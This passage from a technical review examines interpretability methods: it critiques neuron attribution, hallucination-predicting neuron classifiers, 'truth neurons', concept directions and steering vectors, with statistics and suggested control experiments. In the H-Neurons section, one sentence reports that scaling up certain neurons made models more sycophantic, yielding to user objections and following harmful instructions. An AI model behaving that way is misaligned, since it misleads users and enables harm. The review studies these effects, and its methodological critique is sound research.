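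To find out, a researcher would need several sentences for each wording. One fact in one template is a single sentence, so the erasure test of Chen and colleagues has no way to separate the effect of the template from the effect of that sentence. A whole relation, such as capitals, offers enough. With ten templates and 100 countries, each neuron's score splits into three parts:

S = average effect + effect of the template + remaining variation between sentences

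Let σ_T be the standard deviation of the template part and σ_S that of the remainder. With T templates and n sentences from each, the variance of a neuron's mean score is:

variance of the mean = σ_T² / T + σ_S² / (T · n)

If both standard deviations equal 1, the variance is 1.01 for 100 sentences from one template and 0.11 for 100 sentences spread over ten templates. Adding more sentences from the same single template cannot reduce the variance below 1. The scores should come from exact ablation, because an approximation might make different errors on different templates and so inflate σ_T.

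A small σ_T for the important neurons would favour the noise explanation. A large one would show that their effects depend on the template, but interchangeable neurons could still be doing the same job under each wording. The next step is therefore to select neurons on half of the countries and ablate them on the other half, once in the same template and once in each of the others:

| Explanation | Same template, new countries | Other templates, new countries |
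|---|---|---|
| Too few sentences | Weak at first, stronger as n grows | Rises with n to the same level |
| Interchangeable neurons | Strong, even if the selections overlap little | Equally strong |
| Different mechanisms | Strong | Stays weak however large n becomes |

Neurons that the model needs for every text would also look strong in both columns, so the test requires questions about other relations as a control. It should include two tasks known to use different mechanisms, such as the copying and table rules of Bayat Makou and colleagues, to confirm that the procedure can detect the difference.

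## How far pooled neurons and concept directions carry to new data

Averaging over sentences removes only what varies from one sentence to the next. If all the sentences come from one dataset, the average keeps whatever they share, such as a topic, a style or a way of asking questions. The selection may therefore still depend on the dataset, and testing on held-out sentences from the same dataset won't detect this.

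### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. To find out what single units in BERT-base respond to, they collected the sentences that activate a unit most and looked for a common pattern. Their units are the 768 dimensions of a vector that BERT's last layer produces for the whole sentence, not feed-forward neurons.

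Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that described historical events and began with a date, and in novels, to sentences about someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only the Quora data might have concluded that the unit was specific to songs.

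To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each randomly chosen unit, two annotators looked for a property shared by the ten sentences in one dataset that activated the unit most. They did the same for random directions in the 768-dimensional space and for ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they had been chosen for high activation or at random.

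| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of one unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Position along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as real units did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a unit has a special role. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

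Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so each dataset's top sentences come from a different region. Within a region, neighbouring sentences tend to resemble each other, so the sentences at the far end of any direction may share a topic simply because they are neighbours. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

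Some directions kept their meaning. For each of the 768 units, the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation, then checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common words rose or fell steadily from group to group. Chance would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of cases.

| Datasets in which the trend is steady | Share of word-unit pairs |
|---|---|
| A given one | 22.7% to 29.6% |
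| A given two | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| A given three | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

In 1.6% of pairs, the trend had the same sign in all four datasets. This is about 25 times the rate expected if trends in different datasets were unrelated, so global directions exist. But they are a small fraction of the apparent directions in a single dataset.

A trend can reverse from one dataset to another. About a fifth of the pairs with steady trends in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages apparently had opposite signs in the two. Almost none did between the two datasets taken from Wikipedia.

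Bolukbasi and colleagues studied how people interpret units and did not switch any off. Their study doesn't show that neurons selected by pooled attribution fail on new data. Research on hallucination, a language model's tendency to give plausible but false answers, has tested more directly whether they do.

### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for feed-forward neurons whose activity predicts that a model's answer is false. They pooled by training a classifier:

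1. Ask the model each TriviaQA question ten times with random sampling. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always gets wrong.
2. Mark the words in each response that contain the answer itself.
3. At each token, divide the length of a neuron's contribution, aᵢvᵢ, by the length of the whole block's output. Average this share over the answer's tokens, and separately over the other tokens.
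4. Train a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the shares into a probability, to separate the answer tokens of false responses from everything else. Add an L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero.
5. Keep the neurons with positive weights.

They chose the penalty's strength by combining the classifier's accuracy with the model's performance on TriviaQA when the selected neurons were suppressed. In each model, fewer than 0.1% of neurons remained, and usually far fewer. Llama-3.1-8B kept about nine of its 458,752 neurons, and Mistral-7B about 160.

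Gao and colleagues then used the classifier, trained only on TriviaQA, to detect false answers on other datasets. Half of the answers were false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Averaged over six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the accuracies were:

| Test questions | Selected neurons | Same number of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| NQ-Open (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 57.2% |
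| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 71.4% | 58.3% |
| NonExist (questions about invented things) | 80.9% | 62.3% |

The selected neurons beat random ones on every dataset, with one exception. Llama-3.1-8B's classifier scored 43.1% on questions about invented things, worse than both guessing and its random neurons. The selected neurons also lost 7 to 10 percentage points on NQ-Open and BioASQ. Random neurons did better than guessing, which suggests that the signal is spread widely across the network.

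The selection carries over to new subjects, but all these tests use short factual questions, so they don't show whether it carries over to other tasks.

### Six domains or six tasks?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, applied a similar method to six domains and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on each domain and tested it on all six.

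They report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. A perfect classifier gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5, while a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. Because only the ranking matters, AUROC doesn't fall if all scores are higher in the new domain, whereas accuracy with a fixed threshold would. The averages over the five models were:

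| Training domain | Task | AUROC on the same domain | Average AUROC on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer a trivia question | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | Choose a court's holding from five options | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance | Classify the sentiment of a phrase | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | Choose an answer from four options | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Morality | Judge an act, with two possible answers | 0.846 | 0.575 |
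| Code | Say whether code is vulnerable | 0.585 | 0.507 |
| Average | | 0.783 | 0.563 |

The overall gap is 0.22, and it ranges from 0.16 to 0.29 across models. Detection on code was poor from the start, but the gap remains without code, with averages of 0.82 and 0.59. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains.

However, the domains also differ in the task and in what counts as a hallucination. In finance, a wrong sentiment label counts as one, though few people would call it that. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, a classifier can also predict errors from the answer alone. Suppose a model labels 100 wrong acts and 100 acceptable ones, and it outputs "wrong" for 95 of the first group and 45 of the second. It outputs "wrong" in 90% of its errors but in only 63% of its correct answers. A neuron that is active whenever the model outputs "wrong"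 would have an AUROC of 0.63 for predicting errors without carrying any information about truth. On a dataset where the model errs in the other direction, the same neuron would score below 0.5.

Some scores fell below 0.5, such as the 0.210 that the code classifier for Nemotron-4B got on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons which predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in the other, but a bias towards one answer could also produce a score this low.

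The best transfer was between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to the structured reasoning that both domains require. But these are also the only two multiple-choice tasks, so the shared format may explain the transfer instead. A shared format isn't always enough, since morality and code both have binary answers and barely transferred to each other, although the code classifier had little signal to transfer.

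The method also makes it hard to draw conclusions about neurons. Each classifier had at most 1,000 questions and more than 300,000 features. With so many more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and nothing in the training favours the ones that would work in other domains. Vaddi and Vaddi then transferred the whole classifier, including its weights, but two domains could rely on the same neurons and need different weights for them. Retraining only the selected neurons' weights on the new domain would test this.

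The selections also depend on the random seed. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with five seeds, the neuron sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.467. Two sets of equal size with this index share about 64% of their neurons, so about a third of the selection changed within the same domain. Vaddi and Vaddi don't report the overlap between domains, which would have to be clearly below 0.467 to show that the neurons differ by domain.

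Some of the test sets are small, with 26 to 264 answers, which makes individual scores unreliable. On the 26 moral answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the general-knowledge classifier scored 0.876, while the classifier trained on moral questions scored 0.805. The same model's finance classifier scored 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in an appendix on robustness. The average within-domain score in the appendix is about 0.79, close to the main figure, so small samples are unlikely to explain the overall gap.

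### Different neurons, similar predictions

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, kept the task the same and changed only the dataset. They trained separate classifiers on three of the question-answering datasets that Gao and colleagues had used, and tested each on all three. The AUROC values for Gemma 3 4B were:

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on NQ-Open | Tested on BioASQ |
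|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.721 | 0.868 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.702 | 0.809 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.646 | 0.969 |

The average is 0.83 on the training dataset and 0.73 on the others. This gap of 0.10 is less than half the gap Vaddi and Vaddi found. The comparison is rough because the models and method details differ, but it suggests that changing the task caused much of the loss in the six-domain study. Some loss remains even when the task stays the same. The BioASQ classifier was almost perfect on its own dataset but did worst on the others.

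Cavus and colleagues also compared the neurons selected on each dataset, which numbered between four and ten. TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. The NQ-Open classifier still reached 0.809 on BioASQ, so two datasets can share a signal even when their selected neurons don't overlap.

The L1 penalty helps to explain this. If two neurons always have the same activity, the classifier can put all the weight on either one for the same penalty, and which one it keeps depends on small differences in the data. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier left out. Resampling the training data changed the selections considerably, with average Jaccard indices of 0.45 to 0.69. With an L2 penalty, which spreads the weight over correlated neurons, at most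 a quarter of the original neurons were still at the top of the ranking.

Neurons that predict false answers also may not cause them. Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three models, and the rate of false answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues did find a significant fall in Gemma's TriviaQA accuracy, from 49.6% to 47.2%. But accuracy also fell to 48.2% in their control with random neurons from the same layers, so more than half of the fall may have nothing to do with the choice of neurons. And if the selected neurons caused false answers, removing them should have raised accuracy.

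Gao and colleagues measured a different kind of behaviour while multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, give in to a user's objections and follow harmful instructions. The neurons may affect how readily a model goes along with a request without much affecting whether its answers are correct.

### Truth neurons and multiple-choice tests

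In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) pooled integrated gradients instead of training a classifier. They gave six models 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer, labelled A and B in random order. On the questions a model answered correctly, they scored its neurons (including units in the attention blocks) once for the right letter and once for the wrong one, and took the difference. They kept neurons that stood out on at least 40% of the questions, a vote similar to that of Dai and colleagues. They selected the neurons on half of the questions and ran a significance test on the other half.

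They then set the selected neurons to zero and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA and on two other benchmarks, a two-choice version of TriviaQA and MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The changes in percentage points were:

| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | −7.1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | −5.7 | −3.4 | −7.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −22.7 |
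| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | −18.8 | −7.7 | −7.4 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 181 | −8.0 | −11.3 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | −12.5 | −9.2 | −3.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode truthfulness in general because accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 transfer tests. But three of those drops were smaller than one percentage point, and the rest varied widely between models. On TruthfulQA, zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by less than 0.7 points, but Li and colleagues report no such control for the other two benchmarks.

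The results for OLMo-2-7B show why the control matters. Intervening on its truth neurons hardly changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, the dataset used to find them, but lowered MMLU accuracy to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Before the intervention, the model scored only 50.8% on TruthfulQA, about the same as guessing between two answers, so its correct answers were a poor basis for finding truth neurons. The loss on MMLU looks like damage to an ability other than truthfulness.

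All three benchmarks require a letter as the answer, so the ability could be matching an answer to its label. Randomising the order of the options avoids selecting neurons that simply favour A, but not neurons that the model needs for any lettered question. Having the model write out answers to the same questions, without options, would show whether the effect concerns truth or the format.

### Where a global direction is weak

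A concept direction has no selection of neurons that could vary from sample to sample, but it may still represent some examples poorly. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, measured how strongly individual tokens (words in a text or patches of an image) align with a concept vector v:

concept activation of a token = z · v, where z is the token's vector at some layer

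One study compared tokens that people had labelled as part of a concept with tokens from examples without the concept. On one image dataset, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the labelled tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the unlabelled ones. Most labelled tokens looked no different from the unlabelled ones. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token with a very high score, which the study calls a SuperActivator.

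They attribute this to attention. If an attention head both attends to a concept and writes it back into the residual stream, it widens the gaps between tokens' scores. Under certain conditions, the gaps among the highest scores grow fastest, so a few tokens score increasingly higher than the rest.

Averaging over all the tokens in a text can hide a concept. If one token in twenty scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5, the same as for a text in which every token scores 0.5. On three text datasets, Goldberg and colleagues used either the average score or the highest one to predict whether a concept was present. The average gave F1 scores (which combine the share of detections that are right with the share of cases found) of 0.28 to 0.52, and the highest gave 0.45 to 0.70. Detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5% to 10% of labelled tokens exceeded. NEAT's concept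 vector averages over every token of every sentence, so it may mostly reflect tokens unrelated to the concept. Averaging only the highest-scoring tokens would be a simple variant to test.

The global vector was also a less precise target for attribution. Goldberg and colleagues used nine methods to find which parts of an input made it align with a concept, represented by either the global vector or a local one, the mean of the SuperActivators' vectors in that input. In a kitchen image, the attribution for "person" spread over jars and pans with the global vector but was concentrated on the person with the local one. In their main comparison, on one image and one text dataset, attributions made with the local vector agreed with human labels at least as well as those made with the global vector under all nine methods. They also did better on tests that added or removed the highlighted parts.

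Still, the local target depends on the global one, because the global vector identifies the SuperActivators. The comparison also leaves out inputs with no SuperActivator, which have no local target. Goldberg and colleagues attributed concepts to parts of the input, not to neurons, but the same combination could work for neurons. One would use the global vector to find the strong tokens, then score the neurons at those tokens.

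### Average effects and single inputs

Steering tests whether a direction changes what a model does. A researcher builds a vector from contrasting examples and adds it to the residual stream while the model runs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and behaviour. For each question, they took the difference dᵢ between a layer's activations when the model reads the answer that shows the trait and when it reads the other answer. The steering vector is the average:

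v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

They added v with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus that of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of this difference against the multiplier. A negative slope means adding the vector shifts the model away from the trait.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope, even though they came from the same dataset as the examples used to build the vector. An average can hide this variation. If half of the inputs have a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 0.5 and the vector seems to work. NEAT's result on IndiBias may hide similar variation.

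Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that the answer showing the trait was equally often A or B and, where relevant, "Yes" or "No". This keeps a label from dominating the average, but steering still worked better towards one label than the other, and the favoured label changed from dataset to dataset.

They also tested the vectors with new prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually kept working, though less well on average, especially in Qwen-1.5-14B. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

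Because v is the average of the dᵢ, the average of dᵢ · v over the training examples is v · v, which is positive unless v is zero. So activations along v are higher on average for one group of answers than for the other. As Kim and colleagues warned, this is true even of random groups, so it isn't evidence of a concept. It also doesn't determine the sign of dᵢ · v for a single example, or how later layers respond when v is added.

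Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training data that predict whether steering will be reliable. He used 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the models Tan and colleagues had tested. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences dᵢ pointed in similar directions and when v separated the activations of the two groups of answers well.

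More examples don't improve this agreement. Suppose all the differences have length 1, and the average cosine between two different ones is c. The average cosine between a single difference and the vector v is then:

average cosine with v = √(c + (1 − c)/N)

As the number of examples N grows, the cosine between a typical example and the vector approaches √c. With c = 0.04, it is only about 0.2, whether the researcher uses a thousand examples or a million. More examples make the vector a more precise estimate of the average difference, but not a better description of each example. Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

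He also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed or fail on the same datasets. The hallucination classifiers similarly made useful predictions with different neurons. So a direction that works may not be the only one that does, or the one the model itself uses.

Averaging makes a vector or selection almost independent of any one sentence, so the remaining test is to leave out a whole dataset. Gao, Vaddi, Cavus and Li, each with colleagues, selected neurons from one dataset at a time, so their results don't show what pooling across datasets would achieve. A researcher could select neurons from 2,000 questions in one dataset, then from 400 in each of five, and test both selections on a sixth. If the mixed selection does better, the variety of the data matters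 more than its quantity. As with templates, the sample size that counts is the number of datasets, and five is still small. Some of the datasets should also share only a task, and others only a subject, because the six-domain study changed both at once.
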